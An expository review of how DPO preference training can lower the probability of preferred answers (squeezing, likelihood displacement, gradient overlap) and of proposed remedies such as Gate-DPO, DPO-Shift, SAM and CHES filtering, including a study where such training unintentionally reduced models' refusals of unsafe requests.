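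They then compared the two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judging the answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version that had first trained on both answers.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

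The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge: with Claude as the judge, there was almost no difference after two epochs. The comparisons also excluded degenerate answers. These were reportedly less common with the new method, so excluding them may have understated its advantage.

A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that squeezing has stopped. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) tested the same remedy, training on both answers before DPO, on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH and measured log-probabilities on held-out pairs. The chosen answer's log-probability fell by 12.2 with the remedy, compared with 11.9 under standard DPO. The remedy did help with unrelated responses, reducing their average fall from 27.6 to 20.3. The two studies used different models and mostly different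 measures, so their results are compatible. Still, the second study makes the remedy's success in the first weaker evidence for the squeezing explanation.

### Weakening the push on every bad answer

Developers can also leave the bad answer as it is and push it down less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by a factor f between 0 and 1:

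L = −log σ(β·[r_w − f·r_l])

Here r_w and r_l are the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since the start of training. Setting f = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO's loss doesn't change when both answers fall by the same amount, so nothing in it stops them from sinking together. Even an f just below 1 penalizes a shared fall. With f = 0.95, a shared fall of 20 reduces the bracket by 1 and so increases the loss. With f above 1, a shared fall would reduce the loss. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

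Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of ordinary DPO, one step of DPO-Shift changes the chosen answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to 1 − f. The extra change is upward when the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs under Llama 3-8B. The method also usually reduces the margin between the two answers, because it pushes the rejected answer down less. They attribute the chosen answer's fall mainly to the similarity between the two answers, which is a different explanation from squeezing.

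Llama 3-8B had a perplexity of 19.0 on the test set's chosen answers after ordinary DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95. This 5% change made the model assign much more probability to the chosen answers, but it did not make the model's own answers reliably better. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of 10, ordinary DPO scored 6.51, while DPO-Shift scored 6.44 with f = 0.95, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5.

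In Mouiche and Bahi's test on Pythia-410M, DPO-Shift made little difference even to the log-probability of the chosen answer, which still fell by 10.6. They used a factor f that changed during training. Yang and colleagues found that results depend strongly on the choice of f, so this test shows only that the method failed with one schedule on one small model.

### Weakening the push only on improbable answers

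A uniform factor also weakens useful training against bad answers that the model is likely to give. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, replaces it with a gate g that they calculate separately for each rejected answer:

g = σ(α·(s − τ))

L = −log σ(β·[r_w − g·r_l])

The score s measures how probable the rejected answer's tokens currently are under teacher forcing. It is the geometric mean of their probabilities in one version and the 10th percentile in the other. The threshold τ sets the score at which the gate is half closed, and α sets how abruptly it closes. The optimiser treats g as a constant at each step, so it can't reduce the loss by changing g.

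Mouiche and Bahi used α = 50 and τ = 0.10 with the geometric mean. An answer with a mean token probability of 0.2 keeps 99% of its weight in the loss, one at 0.1 keeps half, and one at 0.05 keeps about 8%. The weight never falls below 0.7%. In the percentile version, where τ is 0.005, it never falls below 44%.

A single improbable token at the start of a long answer would have little effect on either score. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.000003 but the other 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the geometric mean is still about 0.7, and the 10th percentile is 0.8. The gate would stay open, since it is designed to close when an answer is improbable in many places.

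The table shows the changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. It includes two other alternatives to DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each answer's change in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
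| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Training on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

(The numbers in the second row don't add up: the changes in the two answers imply a margin of 11.06, not 8.86. Correcting any one of the three figures would still leave the chosen answer's fall at 12.2 or more.)

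Gate-DPO turned the chosen answer's fall into a small rise and almost stopped the losses of unrelated responses. It also widened the margin much less than DPO did, so some of the improvement could come simply from training the model less. However, IPO and the geometric-mean version of Gate-DPO reached the same margin of 8.48, and unrelated responses fell by 7.8 under IPO but only 1.4 under Gate-DPO. The gate therefore seems to reduce side effects more than a smaller margin alone would.

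Cal-DPO also kept the chosen answer's probability from falling, without using a gate. However much squeezing contributes to the damage, developers can apparently avoid much of it by limiting the margin's growth.

It is also unclear how much of Gate-DPO's benefit comes from less squeezing, because the method also trains harder on the chosen answers, as Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge. The gate slows the growth of the gated margin, so DPO's coefficient, which scales the updates for both the chosen and rejected answers, stays larger for longer. On Pythia-410M, the coefficient fell by about 25% during training with the gate and by 43.5% without it.

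The gate also makes negative examples less effective at suppressing rejected answers. DPO made those answers about 280 billion times less likely, while the geometric-mean version of Gate-DPO made them about 1,500 times less likely. A factor of 1,500 may be enough, but the reduction is smallest for answers the model was already unlikely to give, and those are the ones developers would use to guard against rare failures.

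### Does the problem disappear in larger models?

Mouiche and Bahi also trained Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. With the gate, the chosen answer's log-probability rose for all four models on both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. With standard DPO on Anthropic-HH, it fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only by 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, standard DPO raised it by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B.

DPO hardly changed LLaMA-7B, so that model is not good evidence that larger models are immune. Its rejected answers fell by only 0.88, and its margin grew by about 0.8, compared with 14.5 for Pythia-410M. Qwen1.5-7B did learn something, and its margin grew by about 4.2. Its chosen answers lost about 1.5 units of log-probability for each unit of margin, compared with 0.8 for the much smaller Pythia model, so by that measure the larger model did worse. Two models with seven billion parameters can't establish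 a trend, and current frontier models are very different from both.

Mouiche and Bahi also trained for unusually long, running DPO for five or six epochs, while Yang and colleagues trained for one. The comparison between −12.2 and −11.9 comes from the smallest model on one dataset, so it shows that prior training on both answers can fail to protect the chosen answer, but not that this usually happens.

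There is little evidence about the quality of Gate-DPO's answers. Mouiche and Bahi tested Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B on 30 prompts and had two judge models compare the answers. The gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. But with 30 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about nine percentage points, and the 32 results are not independent because they reuse the same prompts.

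### A second explanation, based on curvature

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of classifier and explain squeezing through the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the logits change. They track the residual, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the training label. Ordinary training shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Training against a label reverses the sign of the update, so the residual grows, again fastest in those directions.

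This led them to an existing method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The optimiser first moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies it to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, a suitable version of SAM limits how much probability the favourite gains when training pushes another class down. Under additional conditions, it also slows the fall in the target's probability.

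The standard form of SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues therefore move only the parameters of the output layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of the chosen answers, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones, and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability.

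The theory usefully explains the two guaranteed changes, but those also happen when the target is likely. It explains less well why the other tokens lose more probability when the target is improbable. For a softmax, the total curvature is 1 − Σ_k p_k². In the four-word example, it is lower when "Yes" is rare (0.18) than when "Yes" is common (0.55), yet "Never" and "Don't" lose a lot of probability only when "Yes" is rare. Luo and colleagues also treat the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing, although the chosen answer can lose probability for other reasons, such as its similarity to the rejected one.

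The practical gains were modest. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, DPO with SAM on Pythia-2.8B beat the human-preferred answers 60.5% of the time on Anthropic-HH, compared with 56.4% for ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task, the win rates were 36.6% with SAM and 34.8% without it. The SAM figures use the best of three settings for the size of SAM's initial move. On Anthropic-HH, all three settings did better than ordinary DPO against the human-preferred answers, but only one did better against the model from before DPO.

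Luo and colleagues also tried the method on unsafe prompts with Gemma-2B-IT, this time using the model's own answers. The refusal rate on test prompts was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. If the test set had 65 prompts, as these multiples of 1/65 suggest, the model refused one fewer prompt after DPO and two more after DPO with SAM than it did before training. The experiment also provides little evidence about improbable text, because the model had written the answers itself.

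### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an improbable token causes little squeezing on average because the model rarely samples it. But when the model does sample it and it receives a low score, a simple REINFORCE update pushes it down at full strength and squeezes the other tokens as in the four-word example.

Ren and Sutherland see signs of the effect in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2020), which compared training with rewards between 0 and 1 to training with the same rewards shifted to between −0.5 and 0.5. With the shifted rewards, training directly pushed down poor translations, and the model's predictions became more concentrated. This fits the squeezing account and shows that downward pushes can concentrate a model's predictions. But the negatives were the model's own samples, so the result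 does not show that improbable negatives are especially harmful.

Ren and Sutherland also note that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, avoids strong downward pushes on improbable outputs. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and stops pushing down once the ratio falls below a set limit, often 0.8. Because the limit applies only to the change since sampling, a token that was already rare can still receive a first push. If the model samples it again in a later batch, PPO uses its new, lower probability as the baseline.

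## Why can the preferred answer lose probability too?

The DPO loss falls when the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers widens, which can happen while both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one with −45, and that training takes them to −50 and −85. The chosen answer has lost 10 and the rejected one 40, so the gap has grown by 30. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, yet the chosen answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

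Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. Whether this does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Suppose a user asks about mixing two chemicals, and the preferred answer is "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." The displacement is benign if the lost probability moves to "No, that makes chlorine gas", but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to "Yes, go ahead".

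Papers use these terms differently. Luo and colleagues equate displacement with squeezing, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for DPO's tendency to drive both answers' probabilities towards zero. Here, displacement means only that the preferred answer loses probability, whatever the cause. One possible cause is squeezing, which comes from pushing down an improbable answer. Another, proposed by Razin and colleagues, is that the chosen and rejected answers are too similar.

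They also prove that squeezing can't be the whole explanation. In the classifier that Ren and Sutherland studied, with fixed input features and one-word answers, each small DPO step changes the chosen word's log-probability in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words. This quantity is never negative, so the upward push on the chosen word always offsets the squeezing. The proof covers only one-word answers, so squeezing may still contribute in longer ones.

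### When the two gradients overlap

The chosen and rejected answers depend on the same parameters, so each one's gradient also moves the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what this means for DPO. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, one small step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

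chosen: C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

rejected: C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

Here C is the step size times DPO's coefficient, ‖g‖² is a gradient's squared length, and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when both are long and point in similar directions. The table shows three invented cases, with changes in units of C.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
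|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 | −3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row, so the loss always falls. In the second row, the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the third, the rejected answer becomes more likely, which defeats the purpose of a negative example. On held-out examples from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of both answers trend upwards in one run and downwards in another. They report that the rejected answer's gradient often has a larger norm than the chosen answer's, which causes both log-probabilities to fall.

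The chosen answer loses probability when ‖g_l‖ · cos θ is greater than ‖g_w‖, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Improbable tokens tend to have longer gradients, because the gradient on a token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the rejected answer's gradient is three times as long as the chosen answer's, any cosine above one third is enough to lower the chosen answer's probability. The formula therefore implies that a negative the model is unlikely to generate could lower the probability of a chosen answer that resembles it only moderately, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

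Later work supports the role of similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test with a single pair of answers, both written by ChatGPT-4o. One training step made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely affected unrelated text. It also made lightly edited versions of the chosen answer more likely. If the effect of training spreads to similar text, lowering the probability of a rejected answer that closely resembles the chosen one should lower the chosen one's probability too. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this result for DPO and shows an example in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

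### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting, with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a particular statement, such as one suggesting that the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss increased at any point. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

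| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall | Notable gains for words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

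When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability that the preferred word lost went to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant something else. This effect doesn't require improbable text, because "Never" was one of the words used in the fine-tuning and wasn't foreign to the model.

The step-by-step results are less alarming than the table. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and lowercase "no" had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "No" gained 0.82 in the first five steps, and "yes" or "Yeah" reached the top three in no more than three of the ten runs. After 100 steps, the probability of Gemma's "No" was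 still 0.84 higher than at the start. The fall in the table was therefore temporary, and it wasn't displacement by the paper's definition, which compares the start of training with the end.

The early rise still matters because ordinary training goes over each pair only once or a few times and might stop at that stage. It also happens with IPO, where "Yes" rose by 0.50 in OLMo-1B by step 25 in all ten runs and had again dropped out of the top three by step 100.

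### How "Yes" can gain from a comparison that leaves it out

At each position, a language model computes a hidden embedding h, a vector that represents the text so far. Each token z in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" changes both kinds of vector.

First, the update adds a multiple of h to the unembedding of "No" and subtracts the same multiple from that of "Never". This raises the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. If nothing else changed, "No" could never lose probability, as described above for fixed features.

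Second, it moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_No − W_Never⟩. In an invented two-dimensional example, W_No = (2, 0), W_Never = (3, 1) and W_Yes = (−2, 0), so "Never" is a more emphatic "No". W_No − W_Never is then (−1, −1), and moving h away from "Never" also moves it away from negation in general. If h moves by (−0.5, −0.5), the logits and probabilities change as follows.

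| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" goes from 18 to 49 times as likely as "Never", so the loss falls, but "Yes" gains almost all the probability that the other two lose. In a real model, the first change counteracts the second, and displacement occurs only if the second is stronger.

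Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster when the preferred and rejected unembeddings have a large inner product, and when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction of the difference. They also measured how much of the difference lies along the preferred token's unembedding and how much is perpendicular to it. For "No" and "Never", these parts had lengths of 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. The large perpendicular part helps explain why probability can go to words unrelated to "No". Its relative size doesn't predict how much "Yes" will gain, since the effect was much stronger in OLMo-1B, where the perpendicular part was relatively smaller.

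### Why near-identical answers sink together

Longer answers can also interfere with each other through the words they share. In the earlier pair "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." and "No. The mixture releases oxygen gas.", DPO raises the probability of "gas" after "chlorine" and lowers it after "oxygen".

If the model has similar hidden embeddings for the text up to "chlorine" and the text up to "oxygen", it can't easily raise the probability of "gas" after "chlorine" while lowering it after "oxygen". Suppose "gas" has a probability of 0.95 after "chlorine" and 0.60 after "oxygen". The upward push on its logit is then 0.05 and the downward push is 0.40, so the logit falls in both contexts. The table shows one step of size 1, assuming that the two embeddings are identical and that only the output layer changes.

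| Text | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "chlorine" after "releases" | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| "gas" after "chlorine" | 0.95 | 0.904 |
| "chlorine gas" | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "oxygen" after "releases" | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| "gas" after "oxygen" | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| "oxygen gas" | 0.012 | 0.001 |

"Chlorine" was already so likely that its probability could rise only a little. Every further word that the two answers shared after the error could lower the chosen answer's probability a little more. Negatives made by editing a correct answer carry this risk because they keep some of its wording, even if a script writes them and the model never would. However, training on the edited negatives in *PORT* improved a model's mathematics score, so the interference doesn't always ruin the training.

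Razin and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and let H_l be the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The first term measures how closely the two answers' embeddings align, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses embeddings instead of gradients, so it needs only one pass through the model and no training. The score is approximate because it sets every coefficient to one, while in the exact result each pair of positions has its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. On average, just over 69% of these coefficients were positive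 in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined.

They tested the score on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each group for one epoch. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for all three models. Training on the highest-scoring groups severely reduced the chosen answers' log-probabilities, while training on the lowest-scoring groups increased them.

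The two alternative measures were much worse at predicting displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) had linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. But when Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by edit distance, or by the similarity of the answers' final hidden embeddings, the chosen answers became more probable in almost every group. This doesn't contradict the "gas" example, since few pairs in such datasets probably differ by a single word.

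Length may account for part of the score's success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs has a 268-token chosen answer about braiding hair and a 564-token rejected one. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs contrasts a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token non-answer. Razin and colleagues didn't compare the score with a ranking by length alone, so the test doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from similar content. For their safety experiment, they used a version of the score that divides each sum by the number of tokens.

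### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

The safety experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues dropped 15 and used 85% of the rest, about 370, for training. They sampled two answers to each request from the model they were about to train, either Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

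Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on the test requests were similar. One request was for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama had given two short refusals in slightly different words, but after training it wrote the email.

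The chosen refusals became much less likely, as the account predicts. Choosing the winner at random had about the same effect, so how the reward model ranked the refusals didn't cause the drop. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

The size of the drop seems to depend on the training set-up. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still fell over the epoch. In Luo and colleagues' similar test on Gemma-2B-IT, ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

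### The pairs from other models that did no harm

SORRY-Bench also includes human-labelled answers from a variety of other models. Razin and colleagues used these to make what they call gold pairs, with a refusal as the chosen answer and a non-refusal as the rejected one. Training on them did not reduce the refusal rate, and the chosen answers became more likely. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability, including results for two remedies discussed below.

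| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| The same, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% of own pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The model's own answers caused displacement and other models' answers did not, so external origin is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The UltraFeedback results support this, because all the answers were external and the chosen ones gained or lost probability depending on which pairs the researchers used.

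This doesn't show that external negatives are safer than the model's own. Every gold pair contrasts a refusal with a non-refusal, whereas most of the model's own pairs contrast two refusals. The gold runs also used a learning rate five times lower, because training was unstable at higher rates. Razin and colleagues didn't report how improbable the gold answers were, so we can learn little from the comparison about negatives that the model would almost never write. A fairer test would pair each chosen refusal with either an external non-refusal or one of the model's own, and keep everything else the same.

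In another study, *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and got the best results from pairs in which the model had written both answers. To make these pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The external chosen answers were the dataset's reference solutions, and the external rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's solutions full marks, averaged over two tests.

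| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | External | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External | External | 26.8% | 46.6% |

External rejected answers made the 13B model worse than it was without training. They didn't do this to the 33B model, which even improved when both answers were external. Both models did best when trained on pairs of their own answers. The results probably differ from those of the refusal experiment because of how the pairs were selected. GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight solutions, and Yan and colleagues discarded problems where all the solutions were similarly good or bad. The two answers in each pair therefore differed in quality, whereas those in most of the refusal pairs didn't differ in any way that mattered.

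### Does the rejected answer take over the training?

Yan and colleagues explain why chosen answers lose probability by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to π_w and π_l, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient for the rejected answer is π_w/π_l times as large as the gradient for the chosen one, and this ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes rare. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing the rejected answer, which also lowers the probability of chosen answers that share its wording and spreads probability over answers outside the dataset. The three Ds in the paper's title are the drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, the degradation into suppression and the dispersion of probability.

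Training changes probabilities only by changing the model's parameters. A small change in the parameters changes a probability by that probability times the change in its logarithm, and this factor cancels the ratio exactly. In DPO's gradient, both log-probabilities therefore have coefficients of the same size, which shrinks as the margin grows. The gradient explodes only when it is taken with respect to the probabilities, so it doesn't show that very improbable negatives are the worst kind. The wording the two answers share, which Yan and colleagues also mention, better explains why the chosen answer loses probability.

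Their simulation is informative regardless of the derivation. They trained a small three-layer network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it over a longer run, while the two unseen responses gained. The problem was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started with a probability of 0.12, representing the model's own answers, rather than 0.02, representing external ones. The simulation shows that this can happen but not how large the effect usually is, because a response with a probability of 0.02 is still far more likely than most external text, and the network saw the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs.

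### Holding up the chosen answer

The most direct remedy adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y_w | x)

Razin and colleagues prove that this adds λ‖g_w‖² to the chosen answer's rate of change, which always pushes its probability up. In the second row of the gradient table above, where the chosen answer's probability fell, λ would have to exceed a quarter of DPO's coefficient for it to rise instead. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.0125 at the start of training.

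Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which changes the DPO loss only when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability. It then multiplies the chosen answer's change in log-probability by 1 + λ. In the example that opened this section, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected answer's by 40. With λ = 5, the quantity that training tries to increase is 6 · (−10) + 40 = −20, compared with +30 under ordinary DPO, so the fall in both answers now raises the loss.

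Yan and colleagues tested two remedies, a supervised term and Flex-DPO, which uses separate values of β for the chosen and rejected answers. Lowering only the rejected answer's β is equivalent to DPO-Shift, with f equal to the rejected answer's β divided by the chosen answer's. On a task of writing poems in a strict form, with the chosen answer's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's β below about 0.08 did not consistently improve results. Yuan and colleagues instead suggest rescaling the gradients for the two answers to similar lengths, or training only on the tokens that distinguish the answers.

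Razin and colleagues compared adding the supervised term with filtering the data. To filter, they kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs, and ran DPO on those alone. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though they had tuned λ to give the supervised version the highest refusal rate on the training requests. With so few pairs, the filtered run presumably made far fewer updates. Fewer updates could explain why refusals didn't drop, but not why they increased.

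Adding the supervised term raised the log-probabilities of the chosen refusals. Training on filtered data lowered them, by 45.7 for Gemma-2B-IT, which is not far from the drop of 59.2 without filtering. Yet the filtered models refused more often, so they must have moved probability from the particular refusals in the data to other refusals, which is benign displacement on a large scale. A developer who looked only at the chosen answers' log-probabilities would have wrongly picked the supervised term over filtering.

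Filtering worked only when Razin and colleagues kept no more than about 15% of the pairs, and refusals fell again when they kept more. The highest-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals, so removing all such pairs might have worked as well, but they didn't report that comparison. They also leave open whether the score helps outside safety training, and note that DPO's success on general instructions suggests displacement is often harmless there.

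Filtering also discards pairs a developer may want the model to learn from, such as a correct answer next to the same answer with one dangerous error. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still contain useful information, even if a loss based on the margin extracts it poorly. It proposes trying small changes to the model's parameters and favouring those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

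## Do bad answers from other authors teach less than the model's own?

Training a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers from other models sometimes improves its scores on tests of general ability more than training on its own pairs, and sometimes less. Most studies that compare the two change the source of both answers at once, so they show little about the effect of the rejected answers alone. If pairs from other models do well, the improvement might come entirely from the chosen answers.

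The mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues did vary the source of the chosen and rejected answers one at a time, but whether external rejected answers worked less well than the model's own depended on the model and on who wrote the chosen answers.

### Fresh samples and a downward push

Tajwar and colleagues found in 2024 that sampling from the current model and explicitly lowering the probability of bad answers each improve training, and that the two work best together. Their tests of sampling mostly varied how old the responses were rather than which model wrote them. In one test, a Pythia-1.4B model wrote responses in batches and a reward model scored them. Final scores were higher with small batches, where each update used responses from an almost current version of the model. With large batches, the responses came from older versions of the same model.

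DPO on freshly sampled pairs did best when good answers were rare among the starting model's responses. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the model rarely wrote, fresh samples helped and DPO did much better than supervised training on the preferred responses. When the reward favoured responses of about 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset, neither using fresh samples nor choosing DPO over supervised training made much difference.

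In one test, they did use other authors' answers, training a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback pairs in which models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had written both responses. DPO raised the reward much more than supervised training on the preferred responses alone. Both methods used the same preferred responses, so most of the extra gain presumably came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. Those answers weren't very different from the model's own, though, because it had already been fine-tuned on text from GPT-3.5.

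The chosen answers also became more likely in this run, whereas the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely when Pythia trained on pairs it had written itself. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback answers differed more from each other, which fits the earlier finding that the probabilities of similar answers tend to fall together. The two runs also used models of very different sizes.

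### How much does the rejected answer matter?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than that of the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Each prompt had five external answers, which a reward model ranked. In half of the comparisons, they kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other half, they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

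They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on four tests with more objective scoring: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest results in each set of comparisons, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from their scores.

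| Prompts | What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chosen answer | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Rejected answer | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Chosen answer | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Rejected answer | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The chosen answer clearly matters more on AlpacaEval. On the other four tests, the difference is large for one set of prompts and small for the other.

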